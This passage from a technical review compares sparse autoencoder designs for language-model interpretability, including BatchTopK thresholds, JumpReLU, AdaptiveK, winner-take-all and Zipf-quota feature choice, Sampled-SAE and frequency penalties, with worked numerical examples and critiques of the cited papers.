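Training with TopK and then switching to a fixed threshold is a simpler way to let the number of features vary between tokens, but it brought no benefit when Gao and colleagues tried it. Reconstruction was exactly as good as with a fixed number per token when the threshold let through fewer features on average than in training, and worse when it let through more. With Multi-TopK, the fixed threshold and the fixed number performed almost identically at every level of sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues did find lower reconstruction error with BatchTopK than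 with TopK, probably because a flexible budget during training changes which features the autoencoder learns.

### The single threshold used after training

The threshold $\theta$ that replaces the batch selection after training is, as mentioned earlier, an average of the weakest surviving activations. With $z_{ij}(X)$ for the activation of feature $j$ on token $i$ after the selection has run on batch $X$, Bussmann and colleagues define it as

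$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\min\{\,z_{ij}(X) \;:\; z_{ij}(X) > 0\,\}\Big]$$

The earlier table with three tokens and six features would contribute a 4, the lowest score that mutual choice kept.

The threshold only approximates the batch selection, but the difference should be small for large batches of unrelated tokens. Suppose the number of features above a fixed threshold has a standard deviation of 15 from token to token. The average over 4,096 independent tokens then has a standard deviation of $15/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.23, which is less than 1% of a budget of 32. The threshold may work better than the batch selection, because each batch's cut-off is in effect a noisy estimate of the same number, and averaging the cut-offs removes much of the noise.

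The discrepancy can be much larger when the new text differs from the training text. In an extreme case, a batch of 100 BOS tokens, batch selection with $k = 32$ would have to activate 3,200 features, 32 on each token, because the total is fixed. A threshold would activate only the features that score above it, which might be one or ten per token. The threshold gives the more sensible result, but the average is no longer 32. The designer chooses the sparsity for the training distribution, so a researcher who applies the autoencoder to computer code or very short prompts has to measure it again.

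A single threshold also applies to every feature, even when features need different ones. If one feature's scores are reliable down to 0.5 and another feature gives false positives at scores up to 2, no single threshold works well for both.

### JumpReLU and the price of an activation

JumpReLU avoids this by giving each feature $j$ its own threshold $\theta_j$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train the thresholds together with the rest of the autoencoder, using a penalty on the number of active features itself:

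$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

Unlike the L1 penalty, the L0 penalty adds the same amount $\lambda$ to the loss for a weak activation as for a strong one, so it does not shrink activations. However, it is difficult to optimize because the gradient of L0 is zero almost everywhere.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by looking at the average loss over many tokens. Raising a threshold slightly removes the few activations that lay just above it, so the average changes smoothly. Its slope is

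$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_j} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_j\, d_j\cdot(x-\hat{x})\;\big|\; z'_j = \theta_j\big] - \lambda\Big)\; p_j(\theta_j)$$

where $p_j(\theta_j)$ is the density of feature $j$'s scores at the threshold. The first term in the large brackets is the reconstruction error that removing one of these borderline activations would add, and $\lambda$ is the penalty it would save. Training raises the threshold while borderline activations are worth less than $\lambda$ and lowers it while they are worth more.

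In practice, the slope must be estimated from the scores in a batch that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a window of width 0.001 on normalised data. A wider window would bias the estimate, and a narrower one would include too few scores, making the estimate noisy. The researchers implement this with a straight-through estimator, which uses an invented slope for the step function when computing gradients. The penalty affects only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn only from the reconstruction error, as in TopK.

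JumpReLU would use the same threshold for every feature, as BatchTopK does, if all feature directions were at right angles and every score were correct. Removing an activation of size $\theta_j$ would then add $\theta_j^2$ to the squared error, and training would settle where $\theta_j^2 = \lambda$, giving every feature the threshold $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Real features overlap, and a feature that often gets a moderate score when it is absent would need a higher threshold than one that does not. Separate thresholds are useful to the extent that features differ in this way.

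Like JumpReLU, feature choice implies one threshold per feature, but its quotas fix how often each feature fires, while JumpReLU fixes the penalty for each activation. If the share of Arabic text in the training data doubled, a JumpReLU feature for Arabic script would fire about twice as often. Under feature choice with an unchanged quota, the feature would fire as often as before, and its threshold would rise to exclude the remaining Arabic tokens. The JumpReLU loss also doesn't prevent a feature from firing on a tenth of all tokens or on none.

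The designer cannot choose the average number of features directly either. To compare JumpReLU with autoencoders that had 16, 32 and 64 active features on GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues had to find suitable values of $\lambda$, and ended up with 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer an alternative penalty that aims for a target $T$:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert z\rVert_0}{T} - 1\right)^2$$

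The formula as written applies this penalty to each token separately, so it discourages variation between tokens as well as a wrong average. With a target of 32, a BOS token with one active feature would incur a penalty of $0.94\lambda$, and a token with 80 would incur $2.25\lambda$, even if the average were exactly 32. This would bring back a milder form of TopK's uniformity. Applying the formula to the batch average would avoid this.

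### Predicting k from the input

Another way to vary the number of features is to choose it before looking at the feature scores. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) uses a separate predictor that estimates how complex a text is and sets $k$ accordingly.

To train the predictor, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, based on vocabulary, syntax, density of concepts and similar properties. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the rating from a weighted sum of the language model's activations at the last token of the text. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72 and were typically off by 1.4 points. More flexible predictors did hardly any better. They take this as evidence that the model represents complexity roughly along a single direction.

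The predicted complexity $c$ then determines the number of features through an S-shaped curve:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+e^{-s(\tilde{c}-0.5)}}, \qquad \tilde{c} = \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}$$

Here $s$ controls the steepness of the curve. With the paper's limits of 20 and 320, a text halfway along the complexity scale gets 170 features. One illustration shows a text with 394 features, so that run must have used a higher limit. The autoencoder then keeps the $k$ highest scores, as TopK does.

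Training has three phases. The first fits the probe, the second trains the autoencoder with the probe frozen, and the third adjusts both together, with a penalty that keeps the probe close to its original weights. The loss also includes a small L1 penalty, which TopK does not use, and this may reintroduce some shrinkage.

Unlike BatchTopK, this design needs no substitute rule after training, because $k$ depends only on the input. However, the designer can't simply set the average number of features, which depends on how complex the texts are. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features, although Yao and colleagues count it among the designs that fix the number itself.

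Yao and colleagues report lower reconstruction error than TopK and BatchTopK at equal sparsity, but mainly from experiments that use only the last token of each text. This gives them 250,000 activation vectors for training, whereas Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens. A rating of a whole text also gives little information about how the need for features varies from word to word, which is the variation BatchTopK was designed to exploit. Yao and colleagues say their method can also be evaluated token by token, but ratings of whole texts don't train a predictor to distinguish the technical terms in a difficult legal sentence from its commas and articles.

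## Fixing the number of tokens per feature

In TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, training determines how often each feature fires. An older group of designs limits that frequency directly. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) calls such a limit lifetime sparsity, since it restricts how often one unit is active across all the training examples. TopK instead enforces population sparsity, a limit on how many units are active on one example.

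### A penalty on average activity

Early sparse autoencoders used a penalty to enforce lifetime sparsity. Their units had outputs between 0 and 1, so the designer could treat a unit's average output as a probability. Let $\rho$ be the target average and $\hat\rho_j$ the actual average of unit $j$ over the training examples. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

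$$\lambda\sum_j\left[\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when a unit's average equals the target and grows as the average moves away from it in either direction. With a target of 5%, a unit that averages 20% has a penalty of $0.094\lambda$ and one that averages 1% has a penalty of $0.041\lambda$. The penalty therefore pushes the averages of rarely used units up as well as those of overused units down.

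However, a unit's average output doesn't determine how often it fires. A unit that outputs 0.05 on every example meets the 5% target as well as one that outputs 1 on 5% of examples and 0 on the rest, but only the second is sparse.

Makhzani and Frey add that the penalty works only for some targets, that the right $\lambda$ is often very hard to find, and that the formula doesn't suit ReLU units. A ReLU unit's average activation can exceed 1, which makes the second logarithm undefined.

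### The winner-take-all autoencoder

Makhzani and Frey replaced the penalty with a limit on how many activations each unit keeps in a batch. Their encoder is typically a stack of ReLU layers. For each unit in the last layer, they keep the largest $k$ percent of its activations across the batch and set the rest to zero. With 100 images in a batch and a limit of 5%, each unit keeps its five highest activations. A linear decoder reconstructs the inputs from the kept activations, and gradients from the reconstruction error reach the encoder only through them.

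This is feature choice with equal quotas, and it came ten years before Ayonrinde's paper. Ayonrinde arrived at the rule through mixture-of-experts models and doesn't cite the earlier work.

The main test used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Makhzani and Frey trained the autoencoder without labels, then trained a linear classifier on its features. With 2,000 units and a limit of 5%, the classifier misclassified 1.20% of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 1.35% for their earlier $k$-sparse autoencoder, which used the TopK rule. A second autoencoder stacked on the first, with a limit of 2%, reduced the error to 1.11%.

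The difference between 1.20% and 1.35% is 15 digits, and chance alone could produce a difference about that large. Makhzani and Frey also credit the rule with letting them train larger networks, so part of the gain may come from network size. The result shows that limiting tokens per feature can work about as well as limiting features per token, but it is weak evidence that limiting tokens per feature works better.

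A loose limit produced features that were small local marks, too primitive to help the classifier. A tighter limit produced longer pen strokes and better classification. When the limit was too strict, the features became "too global" and no longer divided a digit into parts.

This may be due mainly to the average number of active units per image rather than to limiting each unit separately. A limit of 5% on 2,000 units allows an average of 100 active units per image, and a limit of 0.5% would allow only ten. Each active unit would then have to account for a much larger part of the digit. Any selection rule with the same average might therefore produce the same global features, but the experiment didn't test this.

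Makhzani and Frey thought the main advantage was in training. Every batch updates every unit, however strict the limit, so they no longer had to lower $k$ gradually, as they had in their earlier design.

At test time they switched the limit off and gave the classifier the plain ReLU outputs. Many weak activations are acceptable for classification, but this solution is of little use for language models, where researchers want to describe each token with a few features.

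### Equal quotas and Zipf quotas

Uniform Feature Choice, the simplest version of feature choice in Ayonrinde's paper, gives every feature the same quota, $m = M/F$. The widest dictionary in the paper's experiments has 24,576 features, or 32 for each dimension of GPT-2 small. If a batch has 1,536 tokens and each token has 32 active features on average, each feature could fire on two tokens, or 0.13% of the batch.

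By coincidence, this would suit the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues described, because Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens. But a feature that should activate on a tenth of all tokens would lose 152 of its 154 activations in an average batch.

Ayonrinde does give an argument for equal quotas. If all features are about equally informative, using them equally often makes each activation tell the researcher as much as possible about the token. But features in existing autoencoders don't fire equally often, so the main version follows their distribution instead:

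$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $i$ is the feature's rank by firing frequency, starting from the most frequent. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how steeply the quotas fall, and $\beta$ flattens the top of the curve. With $\alpha = 1$, the first feature would fire twice as often as the second if $\beta$ were 0, but it fires only 13% more often with $\beta = 6.8$.

A designer can find both numbers by trial and error or by fitting them to an existing autoencoder of the same size. For the fit, Ayonrinde suggests running that autoencoder on 100 million tokens, counting how often each feature fires, and fitting the curve to the ranked counts. For activations of the size used in GPT-2 small, this gave $\alpha \approx 1.0$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$. Ayonrinde fixes $\alpha$ at 1 in the experiments. Similar values worked for dictionaries of different widths.

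The curve explains 98.2% of the variance in the feature frequencies of an autoencoder from Gao's group, and 99.6% between ranks 100 and 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, features fire much less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde considers these features underused, and quotas that follow the curve would make them fire more often. But they may fire rarely because the things they respond to are rare, and the fit can't rule this out.

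The origin of the distribution is also in some doubt. Ayonrinde compares features to words, whose frequencies in English follow the same formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2.7$. On this view, the quotas reflect how often different things occur in text.

Ayonrinde also speculates about a second mechanism, preferential attachment. Features that happen to score highly early in training receive more gradient, become more useful and fire still more often. If this is the main cause, the curve partly reflects which features had an early advantage, and the quotas would make that advantage permanent. The frequencies fall away from the fitted curve at about rank 3,000 at initialisation and about rank 24,000 after training. Training clearly moves the distribution towards the curve, but this doesn't favour either explanation because both predict it.

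Zipf quotas gave clearly better loss recovered than equal quotas, but this doesn't show that the fitted curve is the best alternative.

### How Algorithm 1 sets the quotas

The paper's formula for the feature-choice mask contains an error. It takes the highest scores over the last dimension of the table, the feature dimension, as the TopK formula does. The methods section correctly gives the batch dimension. A programmer who copied the formula would build a token-choice autoencoder instead.

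Algorithm 1 calculates the quotas. Its inputs are the average number of features per token $k$, the number of features $F$, the batch size $B$, the two curve parameters and a maximum quota $m_{\max}$. Its steps, with $k = 32$, $F = 24{,}576$, $B = 1{,}536$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 6.8$, are:

1. Line 1 multiplies $B$ by $k$ to get the total budget, 49,152 activations.
2. Line 2 adds up $1/(i+\beta)^\alpha$ over all ranks, which gives 8.12.
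3. Line 3 divides the budget by this sum. The result, 6,052, is the factor that scales the curve to the budget.
4. Lines 4 to 6 go through the ranks. For each one, they divide the factor by $(i+\beta)^\alpha$, round down to a whole number and reduce the result to $m_{\max}$ if it is larger.
5. Line 7 returns the list of quotas.

The numbers in this example, and those derived from them below, were calculated from the algorithm and do not appear in Ayonrinde's paper.

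| Rank of feature | Quota before rounding | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 775.9 | 775 |
| 10 | 360.3 | 360 |
| 100 | 56.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 6.01 | 6 |
| 6,045 | 1.0001 | 1 |
| 6,046 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| 24,576 | 0.25 | 0 |

The most frequent feature would fire on half of all tokens. Rounding down also removes about 11,000 activations from the budget, and the algorithm does not reassign them to other features, so the average token would have about 25 active features instead of 32. A fair comparison with TopK has to use this lower number.

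The maximum quota $m_{\max}$ has no effect in this example unless it is below 775, but it matters when more features are active. Ayonrinde reports using "0.8% feature sparsity", which at this width would mean about 197 active features per token. The curve would then assign the top feature about 4,770 tokens, although the batch has only 1,536. The first 17 features would all have quotas larger than the batch, so some cap is necessary. If $m_{\max}$ equals the batch size, those 17 features fire on every token, and knowing that they are active gives no information about the text. The paper doesn't give the value of $m_{\max}$.

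### Training in two phases

Ayonrinde starts feature-choice training from a Mutual Choice autoencoder rather than from scratch. The first phase trains this autoencoder with two auxiliary losses, one for dead features and one for features that fire much less often than the Zipf curve predicts. This phase already uses Algorithm 1 to compute the predicted frequencies for the second loss.

The optional second phase fine-tunes the same autoencoder with the quotas in place and both auxiliary losses removed. The stated 10,000 training steps, at 1,536 tokens each, come to about 15 million tokens, although some runs may have stopped earlier, at convergence.

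This order helps because Zipf quotas depend on the features' ranks, and a new autoencoder has no meaningful ranking. After the first phase, the designer can sort the features by how often they fire and assign the quotas accordingly. Ayonrinde speculates that training in phases may also improve performance.

It also makes the results harder to interpret. Every feature-choice autoencoder measured in the paper had already learned its features under mutual choice, with the help of the auxiliary losses, so the measurements don't show what the quotas would do from the start of training.

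### Does every feature fire in every batch?

Ayonrinde writes that feature choice prevents dead features because every feature activates in every batch. In the example, equal quotas would meet this condition by giving each feature two tokens. The Zipf quotas would not, because only the first 6,045 features get a quota of at least 1. The other 18,531, three-quarters of the dictionary, get none.

The outcome depends on the batch size, the number of active features per token and the width of the dictionary:

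| Tokens in batch | Active features per token | Features in dictionary | Lowest quota before rounding | Features with a quota of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 32 | 6,144 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 32 | 24,576 | 0.25 | 18,531 |
| 6,239 | 32 | 24,576 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 130 | 24,576 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 197 | 24,576 | 1.52 | 0 |

At 32 features per token, the widest dictionary would need batches about four times as large. If the 0.8% figure covers all of Ayonrinde's runs up to this width, every quota in those runs was positive. Researchers usually train much sparser autoencoders than these, in which quotas can easily be zero.

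A footnote in the paper makes the weaker claim that batches should be large enough for each feature to activate "every few minibatches". The curve before rounding fits this description, since a quota of 0.25 means one activation in every four batches, but that quota rounds to zero. If each feature keeps the same rank throughout fine-tuning, the rule would permanently stop these 18,531 features from activating. The paper does not say whether the ranks are updated.

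A designer could fix this by giving the rarest feature a quota of 1 in every fourth batch. Rounding every zero up to 1 would be simpler but would raise the total to about 56,600 activations, 15% over budget.

Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. Ayonrinde also reports a dictionary of 16 million features with none dead. With 32 active features per token, Algorithm 1 would need a batch of about 7.3 million tokens to give every feature a positive quota. Even if 0.8% of the features, or 128,000, were active on every token, batches of 1,536 tokens would leave about 2.5 million features without a positive quota. The quotas as described therefore can't explain why no features were dead.

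Giving every feature a positive quota is a problem for rare features. A feature that must fire at least once in every batch of 1,536 tokens fires on at least 0.065% of tokens, but Bricken and colleagues found interpretable features that fire on only about one token in 100,000. Most batches would contain nothing relevant to a feature that rare, so it would have to fire on unrelated tokens, and most of its training signal would come from them. Larger batches would lower the minimum frequency proportionally.

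The rule also doesn't guarantee that every token is selected by at least one feature. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes, in its description of expert choice, that several experts often pick the same token while other tokens are picked by none. Every token that no feature selects would get the same reconstruction, the decoder bias. This should be uncommon with an average of 25 or 32 features per token.

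### When a feature's best score is negative

The paper's constraint requires each feature to match with exactly $m$ tokens, while the abstract allows at most $m$. If $m = 1$ and a feature's highest score in the batch is −0.3, the first version still requires the feature to match with one token, while the second allows it to match with none.

If negative activations are allowed, the feature has an activation of −0.3, and the decoder subtracts 0.3 times the feature's direction from the reconstruction. The feature gets a gradient, so the guarantee holds, but one direction can now represent two opposite things, which makes the feature harder to interpret.

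Under the second, a ReLU sets the score to zero and the feature stays inactive. The winner-take-all autoencoder works this way, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also applies a ReLU before selecting over the batch. This is the right result when nothing in the batch is relevant to the feature. But the feature then isn't updated on that batch, because the gradient of ReLU is zero for negative scores. Makhzani and Frey's claim that every unit is updated in every batch therefore holds only for units with at least one positive score.

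A feature can get stuck in this state. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes how features in ReLU autoencoders stop learning once their scores are negative on all inputs. The paper mentions feature choice as a related design, but its comparisons on language models are between its own method and TopK, so they provide no evidence on whether quotas would help.

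How common such features are depends on the language model. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the score that a feature with encoder weights $w$ gives to an input $x$ into two parts:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation vector over all tokens. The first part is the same for every token. Under TopK, a feature with a low constant part loses to features with higher ones on every token. Under feature choice it cannot lose in this way, because a constant added to a whole column doesn't change which tokens score highest in it. The scores it keeps may still all be negative, however.

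Simon and colleagues derive the probability that a new feature has only negative scores on $N$ tokens:

$$P=\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad C=\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac1N\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\gamma$ is the length of $\mu$ divided by the typical spread of the activations around it. For a batch of 1,536 tokens, $C$ is about 3.2. GPT-2 has a reported $\gamma$ below 1, where fewer than one new feature in 1,500 would have no positive score in a batch. AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, has a reported $\gamma$ of about 15, and by the formula 42% of new features would have no positive score.

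Negative scores were therefore probably a minor problem in Ayonrinde's experiments on GPT-2 small, at least early in training, but they could be a serious problem for other models. Ayonrinde's preprocessing would not prevent this, because it subtracts the average of each token's own 768 entries rather than the average vector $\mu$.

### Using the autoencoder on a single token

Selecting tokens over a batch fails when the batch contains only one token. Every feature with a quota of at least 1 would be assigned that token, so thousands of features would fire on it. The fixed per-feature thresholds described earlier avoid this, but Ayonrinde doesn't explain how to estimate them.

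The closest tested method comes from mixture-of-experts models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, keep a running average of the lowest score that would have fit each expert's quota. Applied to features, the update after each batch would be

$$\tau_j \leftarrow \delta\,\tau_j+(1-\delta)\,z'_{(m_j),j}$$

where $z'_{(m_j),j}$ is the $m_j$-th highest score of feature $j$ in the batch and $\delta$ is close to 1. Sun and colleagues use 0.999, so the average covers roughly the last thousand batches. The thresholds are unreliable at first, so they select over the batch for the first 4,000 steps before switching.

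They also trained models with batch selection throughout and used thresholds only for evaluation, as Ayonrinde proposes. The results depended heavily on how many tokens competed. With 16 experts, selecting among 512,000 tokens gave a loss of 2.840 in training and 2.843 in evaluation with thresholds, while selecting among about 2,000 tokens gave 2.874 and 2.910. The last figure is worse than the 2.893 reached with token choice.

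With 2,000 tokens, each expert still chose about 128. Most features in the example above have quotas far below 128, so their cut-offs would vary much more from batch to batch. The comparison isn't exact, because Sun and colleagues' small groups were single sequences of related tokens, whereas Ayonrinde shuffles tokens from many texts. An autoencoder might also be less sensitive to such errors than a language model whose later layers depend on the routing.

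The running average is also biased for rare features. If the upper tail of a feature's scores falls off exponentially and its quota is 1, the threshold is the average of the highest score in each batch. A few batches with unusually high scores pull this average up, so the feature fires at only 56% of its intended rate. A feature with quota $m$ fires about $m - \tfrac12$ times per batch, so the error is negligible at a quota of 100. With a quota of 1, averaging the midpoint between the lowest score kept and the next one down instead would raise the firing rate to 93% of the intended rate.

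A simpler approach is to freeze the autoencoder after training and set each threshold from one long run over new text. According to the curve, the rarest feature in the widest GPT-2 dictionary activates on about one in 6,200 tokens, so 100 activations would take about 620,000 tokens, a small fraction of the training text. For the rarest of 16 million features, with the same batch size and budget, 100 activations would take about 730 million tokens.

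With fixed thresholds, the quotas hold only on average and only on text like that used to estimate the thresholds. Each feature is therefore guaranteed to be active in every batch only during training. A feature may even be dead on new text if it met its training quota with tokens that barely passed the cut-off.

### How later tokens affect earlier ones

Ayonrinde's other option is to keep selecting over a batch after training, so whether a feature fires on a token still depends on the other tokens in the batch. If the batch contains a whole document, a later token can stop a feature from firing on an earlier one. A finance feature with a quota of 1 might fire on "bank" in the first sentence, but not if a later sentence mentions interest rates and "rates" scores higher. The language model's activation vector for "bank" is the same in both cases, because models such as GPT-2 process each token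 using only that token and the text before it.

Expert choice has the same defect, and it is more serious there because the selection takes place inside the language model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculate how much information about later tokens the assignments could carry. With an average of $K$ experts per token out of $N$ and $R = K/N$, the amount can exceed

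$$K\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token in each layer. For nine layers with 16 experts and two experts per token, this comes to about 50 bits, enough to identify the next token. A model trained to predict the next token has a strong incentive to exploit this.

A sparse autoencoder has no such incentive, because it learns only to reconstruct activations. The leak could still distort measurements of loss recovered, in which the language model makes its predictions from the reconstructions. With 32 of 24,576 features active, the same formula gives a capacity of more than 300 bits per token. Little of this capacity is likely to carry useful information by accident, but evaluating with fixed thresholds avoids the problem.

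*Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), a paper on language models that skip some layers for some tokens, tested two ways to generate text after training with batch-style selection. One adds a loss that pushes selected tokens' scores above a fixed cut-off and other tokens' scores below it. The other leaves the model's main training objective unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict from a token alone whether the selection would include it. A designer could adapt either method to feature choice, but the second would need a prediction for each of thousands of features.

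## Softer limits on how often a feature fires

A quota fixes how many tokens a feature gets in a batch. A designer can also influence firing frequencies without fixing them, either by restricting which features compete on a batch or by adding a penalty to the training loss. One of these methods holds back rare features, while another holds back very frequent ones.

### Sampled-SAE and its pool of candidates

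BatchTopK lets every feature compete for every activation in the budget. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, argue that this creates an "activation lottery", in which features with rare but very high activations displace features that fire regularly at moderate strength. Their design, Sampled-SAE, adds a round of selection among the columns:

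1. The encoder scores every feature on every token in the batch, as usual.
2. A scoring rule reduces each feature's column to a single number.
3. The $k\ell$ features with the highest numbers form a pool. The autoencoder sets the scores of all other features to zero for the whole batch.
4. BatchTopK keeps the $kB$ highest scores that remain.

The designer chooses $\ell$. When $\ell = F/k$, the pool contains every feature and the design is plain BatchTopK. When $\ell = 1$, the pool has only $k$ features, so the table has $kB$ cells, which equals the budget. Every feature in the pool then fires on every token, provided its scores are positive. For values in between, the average pool feature fires on $1/\ell$ of the tokens in the batch. For example, with 6,144 features, 1,536 tokens, $k = 32$ and $\ell = 5$, a pool of 160 features shares 49,152 activations, so each fires on about 307 tokens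 on average, or 20% of the batch, while the other 5,984 features don't fire at all.

Oozeer and colleagues tried four scoring rules. In the table below, $q_{ij}$ is the share of feature $j$'s total activation that falls on token $i$.

| Rule | Score of feature $j$ | Features that enter the pool |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i z_{ij}'^2}$ | Those with the largest sum of squares |
| Squared L2 | $\sum_i z_{ij}'^2$ plus a constant | The same ones |
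| Entropy | $-\sum_i q_{ij}\log q_{ij}$ | Those with the most evenly spread activations |
| Uniform | The same for all | A random selection |

The paper's account of these rules is partly wrong. The first two always select the same pool, because squaring a norm and adding a constant don't change the ranking, but the paper presents them as different. The entropy rule as written favours features that respond to many inputs, because those have higher entropy and the pool takes the features with the highest scores. The paper says it favours features that respond to a few specific inputs.

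The L2 rule favours regular firing much less than the paper's example suggests. In that example, a feature that fires at 10 on half of all tokens is supposed to outrank one that fires at 100 on 5% of them. But over 1,000 tokens, the first has a sum of squares of 50,000 and the second 500,000, so the second ranks higher. It would rank lower only if it fired on fewer than five of the 1,000 tokens. The rule does therefore exclude features whose spikes are rare enough.

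In the earlier table with three tokens and six features, $k$ is 2. With $\ell = 1$ and the L2 rule, only A and B enter the pool, and they fire on all three tokens for a total score of 32.8. A pool of three (A, B and C) gives the same result as mutual choice, with a total of 39. If feature F scored 6.5 on token 3 instead of 0.7, it would fire there under both mutual choice and feature choice with equal quotas. The pool of three would still exclude F, because C has the larger norm (7.4 against 6.5), and token 3 would keep only A's score of 4.

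Quotas therefore protect rare features, whereas Sampled-SAE excludes many of them from each batch. A feature for Arabic script might be relevant to only two of 1,536 tokens. To match the norm of a feature that fires on 307 tokens, it would need activations about 12 times as strong. A feature outside the pool also gets no gradient from the reconstruction error on that batch.

When trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, Sampled-SAE improved some benchmark scores but made reconstruction worse. With the L2 rules, two to three times as many features fired on more than 10% of tokens as with BatchTopK. This partly follows from the rule itself, because the average pool feature must fire on 20–33% of the batch when $\ell$ is between 3 and 5, the range that gave the best results on one benchmark.

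They also designed a direct test of the activation lottery, using artificial data with 1,024 known features in 256 dimensions. The features varied in frequency and strength. BatchTopK reconstructed 99% of the variance, but Sampled-SAE trained too poorly for them to make the comparison. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that a batch of a few hundred samples would contain nearly all 1,024 features, so any smaller pool would have to leave some out.

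Like feature choice, Sampled-SAE still depends on the batch after training. When the batch contains a single token, the L2 rule ranks features by the size of their score on that token, so the pool has no effect and Sampled-SAE becomes ordinary TopK.

### A penalty on very frequent features

Features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens often seem uninterpretable. In a 2025 report on several interpretability projects, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the JumpReLU loss to discourage such features.

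The standard L0 penalty doesn't specifically discourage features that fire often, because average L0 determines only the average firing frequency across features. One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 features that each fire on one token in 1,000. If the frequent feature helps reconstruction more than the 500 rare ones, training will produce it.

Smith and colleagues add a term that grows with the square of the frequency. With $\hat p_j$ for the share of tokens in the batch on which feature $j$ fires, the new penalty has the form

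$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{F}\left(\hat p_j+\frac{\hat p_j^{\,2}}{p_0}\right)$$

where the first term is the L0 penalty, averaged over the batch, and the designer chooses the frequency scale $p_0$. For features much rarer than $p_0$ the first term dominates, and the penalty is almost the same as before. For features much more frequent than $p_0$ the second term dominates.

Differentiating with respect to $\hat p_j$ gives the price of an activation, which now rises with frequency instead of staying at $\lambda$:

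$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{2\hat p_j}{p_0}\right)$$

If $p_0$ is 10%, the penalty for an activation is $1.2\lambda$ for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, $3\lambda$ at 10% and $11\lambda$ at 50%. In the earlier simplified case, where thresholds settle at the square root of this penalty, a feature that fires on half of all tokens would have a threshold about 3.3 times as high as that of a very rare feature.

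The penalty differs from a quota in two ways. A feature can still fire on half of all tokens if its activations reduce the reconstruction error enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty also doesn't push rare features to fire more often, so it doesn't help prevent dead features.

The authors also considered penalising only the squared frequency. That version would come close to feature choice with equal quotas, because the average squared frequency splits into two parts:

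$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_j \hat p_j^{\,2}=\bar p^{\,2}+\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)$$

For a fixed average frequency $\bar p$, the penalty is smallest when every feature fires equally often. The researchers decided against this penalty because it produces neither very frequent nor very rare features, and they wanted to leave the rare ones unaffected.

The change suits JumpReLU, which, unlike TopK, has a sparsity penalty to modify. In the original JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected such a change to be possible but warned that JumpReLU might then lose its advantage in reconstruction over Gated autoencoders, which have fewer features that fire very often.

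Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The penalty largely eliminated very frequent features and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU at the same average sparsity, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

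The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. A simple average over all features barely changes when a few dozen very frequent ones are removed. Smith and colleagues therefore prefer weighting each feature's score by its firing frequency, so that a feature active on half of all tokens counts as much as 500 features active on 0.1% of them. They justify this with the extreme example of an autoencoder that uses most of its features for specific pairs of words and a few uninterpretable, constantly firing features for all the remaining reconstruction. Such an autoencoder would do very well on the simple average.

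The designs showed no clear pattern by the simple average. By the weighted average, the new penalty tended to do better than standard JumpReLU, though Gated autoencoders scored best when few features were active per token. Once the number of active features passed a certain point, interpretability under the new penalty rose as more features were active, while in nearly all other cases it fell. The authors have no good explanation for this.

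They also worry that the penalty may only split a frequent feature into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. Such a split does lower the penalty. With $p_0$ at 10%, the penalty for a feature that fires on 40% of tokens is $\lambda(0.4 + 1.6) = 2\lambda$. If four features each fire on a different quarter of those tokens, their total penalty is $4\lambda(0.1+0.1) = 0.8\lambda$, although the total number of activations is the same. Weighting by frequency can't reveal the split, because the four features together have the same weight as the original.

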